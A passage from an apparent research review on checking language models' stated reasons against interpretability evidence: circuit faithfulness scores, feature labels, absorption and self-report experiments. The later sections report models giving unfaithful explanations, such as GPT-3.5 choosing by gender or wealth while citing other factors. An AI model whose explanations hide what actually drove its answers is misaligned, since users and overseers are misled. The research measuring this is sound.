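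Other researchers are trying to avoid the problem or learn to detect it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses groups of directions that depend little on one another, without rewarding their effect on the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives pretrained models extra pathways that have no effect when the models run on the benchmark prompts. Since the researchers know which interventions use these pathways, they can measure how well a detector finds those interventions.

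### One circuit with many scores

Patching whole heads avoids the problem of misleading directions, but the resulting circuit's score still depends on how researchers test it. Wang and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of a model. They replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with its average output on sentences that had three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of Mary's lead, which they reported as its faithfulness.

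*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Ablating with outputs from individual three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every token position. Ablating individual connections between model components instead of whole heads raised it. The test that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit gave a median score well above 100 per cent, so the ablated model preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

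The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose Mary's lead is 4 in one sentence and 1 in another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 2. The average lead is 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100 per cent. If we instead score each sentence separately, we get 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

An average score can also be a poor guide to a particular answer. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent for some sentences. Scores were systematically lower when the correct name came first, as it does in "When Mary and John went to the store". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference. A circuit found on sentences with the correct name first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the correct name second. A circuit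 found on sentences with the correct name second scored −0.25 and 0.12 on the same two types. A user who asks a model for its reason is asking about one answer, so a circuit's average score is weak support for using that circuit to judge the reason wrong.

The type of ablation also determines what the circuit explains. Setting a head's output to zero removes all its information, including anything that makes the model more likely to write a name. Replacing the output with an average over three-name sentences keeps that information and removes what varies between sentences, such as which name to copy. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros for studying how GPT-2 comes to write a name at all, and averages for studying which name it writes. "John was already mentioned" explains why the model wrote Mary rather than John, so it should be tested with averages. A reason such as "people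 give drinks to other people" might explain why the model wrote a name at all, and should be tested with zeros.

Setting heads to zero can also make an unimportant set of heads look important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept only a chosen set of heads in a Llama model and set the others to zero. Keeping only a comparison set preserved accuracy well, but removing that set from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed some that interfered with the task.

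### Benchmarks for circuits

Newer benchmarks fix some of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. *MIB*, the source of the carry test for addition, specifies the alternative input for every prompt and calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

where each term is a logit difference. The benchmark calculates this at ten circuit sizes and reports two summaries. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, while the other measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. A circuit that strengthens the preference for "Mary" beyond the original can do well on the first and badly on the second. The second is more relevant to a stated reason, which is about what the model did, including any parts that worked against its answer.

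Using one fixed test makes scores comparable, but it favours methods that resemble the test. *MIB* scores circuits by patching in activations from the alternative inputs. For the name task in GPT-2, one method's circuits had an average distance from the full model of 0.03 when it found them with the same kind of patching, and 0.29 when it patched in average activations instead. Lower is better, and random circuits scored 0.75. *MIB* also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the task, to check how well each method recovered the right connections. Average activations did slightly better on that check, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73 for activations from the alternative inputs, where 1 is perfect.

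Several recent studies also remove the circuit from the model and measure the effect. Keeping only the circuit shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, but the full model might rely on other parts. Arora and colleagues report a completeness score, which is 0 when ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating everything. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a similar measure because other components may compensate for a missing circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and each beats all 100. Beating random circuits is a useful minimum standard, but a circuit can meet it and still omit an important part of the computation.

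Wang and colleagues' tests had already shown why sufficiency is not enough. A smaller version of their circuit, without the negative and backup name movers, came closer than the larger one to the full model's average lead but was clearly less complete. The larger circuit also failed their hardest test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two leads differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead.

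### When the two accounts disagree

Patching the whole layer 8 perceptron doesn't weaken Mary's lead. A researcher who found only the direction in that perceptron might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 chose "Mary" by reading the order of the names there. A stated reason about John's earlier mention would then seem to omit the important step, though the mistake would be in the mechanistic account. In other cases, the mechanistic account could be right and the stated reason wrong, or each could describe a different part of the process.

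A more useful way to settle a disagreement between the accounts is to test the model on a new input for which they predict different answers. "Already mentioned" and "as the giver" predict different answers for the sentences that repeat both names, and testing the model on them revealed gaps in both the stated reason and the circuit. This test doesn't assume that either account is correct. If neither predicts the model's answers, the researcher has no basis for judging the stated reason by how well it matches the circuit.

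Agreement needs checking too, because an AI system might repeat an account it has read. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response where GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. If an AI agent reports finding the same circuit, researchers need to see the experiments behind that finding before counting it as independent support.

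## Feature labels: when the mechanistic account is also put into words

Suppose a model classifies a review as negative and gives the reason "because the word was negative", while a researcher traces the answer to a feature called "words related to disappointment". The feature's name is only a short description, probably written by another language model, and it could be wrong. It is also vague, since "refund" and "unfortunately" are both related to disappointment. Comparing the two phrases to decide whether the accounts agree can therefore give the wrong result, even if the model's reason is true.

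Tigges and colleagues chose positive and negative adjectives first, so they knew what to call the direction that separated the two groups. Researchers now often find features without choosing a concept first, so they have to name them afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths, most of which are 0. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives an approximation *x̂*. Training minimizes

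(squared distance between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (total strength of the features)

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes using many features, with λ setting the balance. (The transcoder behind Haiku's attribution graphs is similar, but it predicts the perceptrons' outputs instead of reproducing its own input.)

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small, whose activations contain 768 numbers. The largest dictionary has 98,304 features, of which about 44 are active at a time. Training doesn't specify what any feature should mean, and there are too many for people to label by hand.

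### How language models write and score labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labelling of individual neurons. They showed GPT-4 some texts marked with a neuron's activity and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity at each token of some sample texts. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

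In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to sparse autoencoders and introduced tests that take less compute. In detection, a model takes the label and a text and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model predicts whether they fit the label.

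Researchers still use variants of these methods. A typical procedure, from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has four steps:

1. The researchers sort documents into groups by how strongly they activate the feature, with a separate group for documents that don't activate it.
2. They take ten documents from across the groups, cut each to a snippet around its most active token, and highlight the active tokens.
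3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describes the feature in 20 words or fewer.
4. Gemini reads the description and 50 documents, and predicts which group each document came from. The score measures how well the predicted order matches the real one.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models each write feature labels and test the other's. Some of the test texts activate a similar feature but not the labelled one. This makes the test harder, because a label such as "negative words" may distinguish film reviews from tax law without distinguishing the feature from similar ones.

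The choice of examples affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most strongly activating texts are specific but fail on texts that activate the feature more weakly, while labels based on samples from the whole range of activation strengths can be too broad. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random sample, the model writing the label and the label's wording. These choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

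A high score may not even depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. The texts that activated a feature were usually 17-token snippets centred on its strongest activation. A simple rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979. Language models given the label scored 0.838, and guessing would score 0.5. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule that only counted the marks, and depended less on this reconstruction, scored 0.969.

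This doesn't show that the language models took the same shortcut. In the few cases where the middle token suggested the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. When Chen cut texts at random points to remove the clue, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331. The correlation was only 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features, so the labels did contain some information. Shuffling is a simple control that would make any label score easier to interpret.

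### Testing labels with chosen words

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8. (This is a different team from the one that studied ChatGPT's ratings of words in film reviews.) They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on every word or phrase that fits it and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, which the researchers put into sentences. They also searched a large collection of texts for other words that activated the neuron.

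On average, a neuron was active for 64 per cent of the words that fitted its label, and the label fitted 50 per cent of the words that activated the neuron. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56. The score was 0 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels were far better than chance but still unreliable. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

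The original scores did not reflect these errors because they were based on only ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". Only a text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If one text in a hundred contains it, the chance that at least one of five random texts does is about 5 per cent, so the label would usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

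Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels matched how GPT-2 XL used the neurons. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If neurons labelled "years" carry the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They tried this on several tasks, including converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a relevant label, then swapped increasing shares of them.

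On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best labels worked about as well as swapping random ones. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that tracked those words best accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, and choosing by label mostly missed these neurons. No single neuron was enough to change the answer on any task.

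These results don't refute the labels as descriptions of what activates each neuron. OpenAI had warned that its method did not cover a neuron's effects on later parts of the model. But a stated reason also implies that the concept affected the answer, which a label based only on activating texts can't show. Paulo and colleagues therefore also label features by how changing them affects the model's output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it.

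### Vague and shared labels

Even an accurate label may be vague. Huang and colleagues quote one that reads "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which doesn't settle whether 1995 should activate the neuron. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 labels contained "related to". If a researcher asks a language model to judge whether "because the word was negative" matches "words related to emotion", the score will probably depend on how lenient that model is.

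Many features also have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had labelled in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts gave 82.1 per cent of these features a label that at least one other feature shared, and labelled 101 of them "plural nouns". Their notes show that these 101 features differ. For example, some respond mainly in scientific text, and others help to predict "are". If a model writes "are" and explains that the noun was plural, finding an active "plural nouns" feature isn't enough to support that reason, because that feature may not influence verbs.

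McCann suggests dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, which would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101. That seems too harsh, since features at different layers can carry the same information and should then have the same label. McCann's better suggestion is to test whether a label lets a judge distinguish texts that activate its feature from texts that activate a similar one.

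More precise labels would help too. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a structured language. The resulting descriptions were as accurate as free text, but shorter and more consistent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, used AI agents to propose competing labels and test them on specially written prompts, which produced better labels than asking for a single description. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judge to be wary of labels such as "things" and "important words".

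### One neuron, three apparent meanings

A label may also hold for only one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the pattern depended on where the sentences came from:

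| Source of the sentences | What the top examples had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions on Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | A character took out an object |

Someone who had looked only at sentences from Quora might have labelled the neuron "questions about songs". The neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activations seemed just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80 per cent of those for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

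The main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, just as the northernmost houses in a town are often in the same neighbourhood. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different cluster in each dataset. Annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since some annotators reported far more patterns than others.

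The illusion matters when researchers use a feature label based on general web text to judge a model's stated reason about a film review. In film reviews, a feature labeled "legal disputes" might respond to courtroom dramas or to angry reviewers. The researchers should check what activates it in other reviews before deciding that the model's reason left out something important.

### "Because it starts with S"

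Spelling is a useful test of labels because researchers can easily check whether a word starts with a given letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify each letter from the model's activations, then looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best matched each probe. No autoencoder's features were as accurate as the probes.

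In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has an S component about a fifth the size of feature 6510's, but the feature is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of S information to the activation.

Turning off feature 1085 greatly reduced Gemma's preference for the answer "S", while turning off any other feature had little effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from feature 1085, turning off the rest of it had no significant effect. They call this absorption because the specific feature has taken over part of the general one.

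The penalty on feature strength explains why it happens. Let *s* be the direction for starting with S and *h* the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short". The activation for "short" is then *s* + *h*, and the autoencoder can reproduce it in two ways:

| | Active features for "short" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "starts with S" (direction *s*) and "short" (direction *h*), each at strength 1 | 2 |
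| With absorption | "short" (direction *s* + *h*) at strength 1 | 1 |

Both are perfectly accurate, so training favours the one with the lower total. If the "short" feature absorbs only a fraction δ of *s*, the total is 2 − δ, which still falls as δ increases. The general feature remains useful for words that don't have their own feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer features at a time.

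Suppose Gemma puts "short" under S in an index and explains, "because it starts with S." The S information was in Gemma's activation and affected the answer, but the autoencoder had assigned it to the feature labelled "short", a label that doesn't mention spelling. A researcher finds that the feature labelled "starts with S" is inactive and that turning it off changes nothing, while the "short" feature has a large effect. The researcher misses the S information and concludes that Gemma recognized the particular word and that its stated reason is false.

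The reason "because it starts with L" could fail in the same way for a word with its own feature, and it could also fail because of capitalization. In a dictionary for the first layer, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". A researcher who had labelled only the second feature "starts with L" would find it inactive on "lemon" and might wrongly reject the reason.

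A fairer test would erase the letter's direction from the whole activation, whichever features contain it, and compare the effect with that of erasing random directions, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. The stated reason would have good support if erasing the letter's direction had an effect and erasing random directions did not. Like Bhan and colleagues' test, this one needs labelled examples of the concept.

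Matryoshka autoencoders can reduce absorption by training small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, which makes them more likely to keep general features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they reduce absorption substantially but don't eliminate it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that in image models they still allow a softer form of absorption, which can go undetected when a test checks only whether each feature is on or off.

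### Larger dictionaries, different features

The separate features for "l" and "L" are an example of feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several specific ones in a larger dictionary. Splitting need not be a problem if the researcher finds all the specific features. Leask and colleagues identified two further problems. Small dictionaries leave out some of the information in the activations, and large ones can merge separate concepts.

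To test for missing information, they added features from a dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768, one at a time. Some made the smaller dictionary's reconstructions worse because they duplicated features it already had, while others improved them by adding new information. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". If a dictionary lacks a feature for something mentioned in a stated reason, a researcher may mistake the feature's absence for evidence against the reason.

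Merging is another result of the penalty on feature strength. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have a separate feature for each combination and activate only "blue square", which lowers the penalty. A researcher testing the model's stated reason, "because it was blue", would then find no "blue" feature, even if the model represented blue separately.

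Leask and colleagues found evidence that a single feature can merge several concepts by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions.

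Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that increasing the size could worsen the match with concepts people had marked in images. Researchers testing stated reasons should try several sizes and report all the results, so that they don't pick the size that gives the result they prefer.

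### Grouping features before the comparison

Researchers can also group related features before testing a reason, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas features in Haiku's attribution graph. Grouping works well for the "l" and "L" features. Chanin and colleagues treated an extra feature as part of a split if adding it to a classifier raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. They chose that threshold by inspecting examples, but report that any value from 0.01 to 0.05 works well.

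Absorption is much harder to fix by grouping. A complete group for "starts with S" would have to include the feature for "short" and every other word feature with an S component, and the labels don't show which features have one. The researcher could select features by how closely their directions match the probe's direction. But turning off the whole group would also remove other information about those words, such as their meanings. To avoid that, the researcher would have to remove only the S component from each feature. The test would then depend on the probe's direction, and the grouping would add very little.

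Large groups can also score well whatever their labels say. Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar labels and trained a classifier to predict from their combined activity whether a word fitted the label. They did the same with random neurons:

| Neurons in the group | F1, similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

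Larger groups of neurons with similar labels scored higher, but their advantage over random neurons fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Reporting only the 0.73 score would attribute to the labels a result that is mostly due to the classifier.

An autoencoder might be able to learn the groups itself. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that earlier hierarchical autoencoders learn general and specific features without identifying which belong together, and presents a method meant to learn those relationships. Researchers would still need to test whether the resulting groups match the concept in the stated reason.

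Grouping therefore solves some cases of splitting but requires another judgement from the researcher. Researchers can limit the influence of that judgement by fixing the grouping rule before they read the model's reason, and by comparing each group with random groups of the same size. They should also repeat the test with other reasonable groupings. If the reason "because it starts with L" passes under some groupings and fails under others, they should report that disagreement instead of a single score.

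## Known preferences: checking reports at the level at which they are made

Researchers can test a stated reason by measuring what it is about, rather than by grouping features to match it. If a model says it preferred a flat mainly for its size, the model's choices between other flats can support or refute that claim, whichever features and circuits produced them. Researchers can also train models to make statements about features and patches, which interpretability methods can check directly.

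### Preferences assigned at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that the researchers knew in advance. They invented shopping habits for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each product had five attributes, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights.

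They then asked for 50 new choices per character and estimated each model's weights from those choices. The measured weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the models were given more pairs of options and stated how heavily they weighted each attribute, without naming a choice. These stated weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

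Common sense can't explain this result, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues also put the same questions to the original models, before any fine-tuning. The original models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' measured weights. Nor could the fine-tuned models infer their weights by looking back at their choices, because no conversation contained both the choices and the questions about the weights.

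### A choice between two condos

An invented example with two attributes shows how the comparison works. Suppose Macbeth's assigned weights are 80 for size and −40 for ceiling height. Sizes run from 500 to 1,500 square feet and ceilings from 8 to 12 feet, and we convert both to a scale from 0 to 1. Condo A has 1,000 square feet and 12-foot ceilings, while condo B has 800 square feet and 8-foot ceilings. Their totals are:

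- A: 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 1 = 0
- B: 80 × 0.3 − 40 × 0 = 24

Macbeth therefore chooses B, the smaller condo. A model trained on such choices may learn slightly different weights, so the researcher estimates them with a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit the model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = *w*₁ × (difference in size) + *w*₂ × (difference in height)

Suppose the best fit is *w*₁ = 5 and *w*₂ = −3. For these two condos, the log-odds of choosing A are 5 × 0.2 − 3 × 1 = −2, or a probability of about 12 per cent.

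Suppose the model states weights of 70 and −20. The two scales differ, so only the ratio between the weights matters. The model's choices imply that its dislike of high ceilings is 60 per cent as strong as its liking for space, but its stated weights imply 29 per cent. The stated weights still give B the higher score here. If A had 1,100 square feet, they would give A the higher score (70 × 0.3 − 20 × 1 = 1), but the model would still usually choose B. The report correctly identifies what the model likes and dislikes but misstates how it trades one against the other.

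We can't calculate a useful correlation from this character alone. With only two attributes, any report that ranks size above ceiling height has a correlation of 1, even if it says the model likes high ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling 500 weights for each model. Their correlations of about 0.5 mean that the stated weights account for between 25 and 30 per cent of the variation in the measured ones. That is far better than chance, but any single stated weight could be badly wrong.

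### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result they cite for people is about 0.80.

The training also helped with 100 new characters to whom the researchers had not assigned preferences, so the models used their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that the training did more than teach the assigned weights. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models could again have relied on common sense, and another model with similar ideas about the characters might have reported the weights just as well.

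Even the results for assigned preferences don't show where the reports come from. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning could have stored a fact about the preferences, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model retrieves without monitoring how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility and don't claim that the models introspect. A retrieved fact would still describe the model's choices accurately, but it might become outdated if later training changed the choices without updating the fact.

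### Shared weights for choosing and reporting

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, where they could examine the mechanism. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on choices alone. All learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. After training, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports tended to contradict their choices, and nobody has explained why.

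In a tuned version of the largest model, accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Over the same period, the learned preferences moved about five or six layers earlier in the model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that produce words can use only information stored in early enough layers. To test this, they confined training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained later layers as well.

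They also tested whether choosing and reporting depend on the same weights. They taught new characters to the accurate and inaccurate versions of the largest model, storing each character in a small set of added weights called an adapter. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average cosine similarity was 0.34 for 32 accurate models and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of that effect.

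This resembles the patching profiles discussed with two-step recall, where the objection was that two computations can use the same parts for different purposes. That objection is weaker here because each adapter holds little besides one character's preferences. A bigger problem is that all the accurate models were built on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on another, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the checkpoints.

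The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are true but come from a mechanism unconnected to its choices. Comparing stated weights with choices would not identify such a model, because its reports and choices agree.

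### Everyday concepts in a question

Models usually state their reasons in words rather than as lists of numbers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, citing age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

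Their method turns this kind of check into a score:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to remove or replace one concept at a time, leaving the rest unchanged.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers calculate each concept's causal effect, which is how far the edits shift the distribution of answers. (They measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if nothing changes and 0.19 if an even split between two answers becomes 80 to 20.)
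5. GPT-4o judges how often the explanations cite the concept as an influence.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between the causal effects and the citation rates.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The models had to choose which man was "generally incompetent" or answer that this was undetermined.

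| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect (cited) | GPT-4o: effect (cited) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect (cited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 (100%) | 0.03 (100%) | 0.03 (55%) |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 (2%) | 0.03 (0%) | 0.03 (0%) |
| Their wealth | 0.28 (2%) | 0.64 (0%) | 0.03 (10%) |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and both GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, the GPT models often picked the man asking for help. The question was no less ambiguous, so ambiguity alone can't have been the reason. Matton and colleagues attribute the original answer to safety training that discourages judgements about social groups. That is plausible, but the edits can't confirm it, because they show only that wealth mattered,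 not how the models used it.

The individual effects in the table are more informative than the scores. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though it almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect on its answers. For Claude, all three effects were the same to two decimal places, so its score of 0.45 must depend on tiny differences and on the statistical model, which pools information across questions.

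Across 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this ranking means little. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

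The method has trouble with correlated concepts. If a patient's refusal of treatment and her remarks about her weight both suggest the same illness, removing only one may barely change the model's answer even if the model uses both. GPT-4o also occasionally makes mistakes in its edits. The effects describe how answers vary over many samples, not what caused any one answer.

### Edits compared with activations

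In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. If the model had said "I was misled by the parameter names", that reason would therefore have been well supported.

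The researchers then tested whether reading a model's activations helps predict such results. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

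As with the decoded bridges in two-step recall, finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that it affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching because they thought it would come close to running the experiment itself, so the result applies only to tools that read activations.

### Training models to report mechanistic facts

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains models on three tasks, one of which is the patching task described with two-step recall. In another, the model receives the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature, inserted where a word would normally go, and describes what activates the feature. In the third, it sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B" and predicts what the answer would be without the hint.

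For each task, the researchers trained a copy of the model under study and a different model on the same kind of data. The table gives an AI judge's score out of 100 for feature descriptions and the percentage of exactly correct predictions for the other tasks.

| Task | Model under study | Trained copy of that model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) |
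| Predicting patching results | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama) |
| Predicting patching results | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Predicting the answer without the hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama) |
| Predicting the answer without the hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3 8B) |

The copy did better every time. Without training, Qwen correctly predicted its own results only 5 per cent of the time for patching and 9 per cent for hints. The paper concludes that models have privileged access, meaning they can use information about themselves that other models can't.

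For feature descriptions, the results look more like compatibility than self-knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the copy can already process activations in Llama 3.1's format. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, scored 77.0 on Llama 3.1's features, as good as the copy's score. Its activations closely resemble Llama 3.1's, so it can interpret a direction taken from that model. Llama 3.1 70B is much more capable, but it scored only 63.9 when it had to learn the conversion between the two formats from scratch. With the conversion trained beforehand, it scored 74.1.

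The patching results also depend less on internal information than they seem to. The model normally receives the patched activation along with the prompt, the layers and the token. When the researchers withheld the activation during training and testing, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent, and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2, so most of the skill must come from the prompt and the patch's location. Even without the activation, each copy did better than the different model did with it. A copy may have an advantage because it can work out how it would complete the prompt itself.

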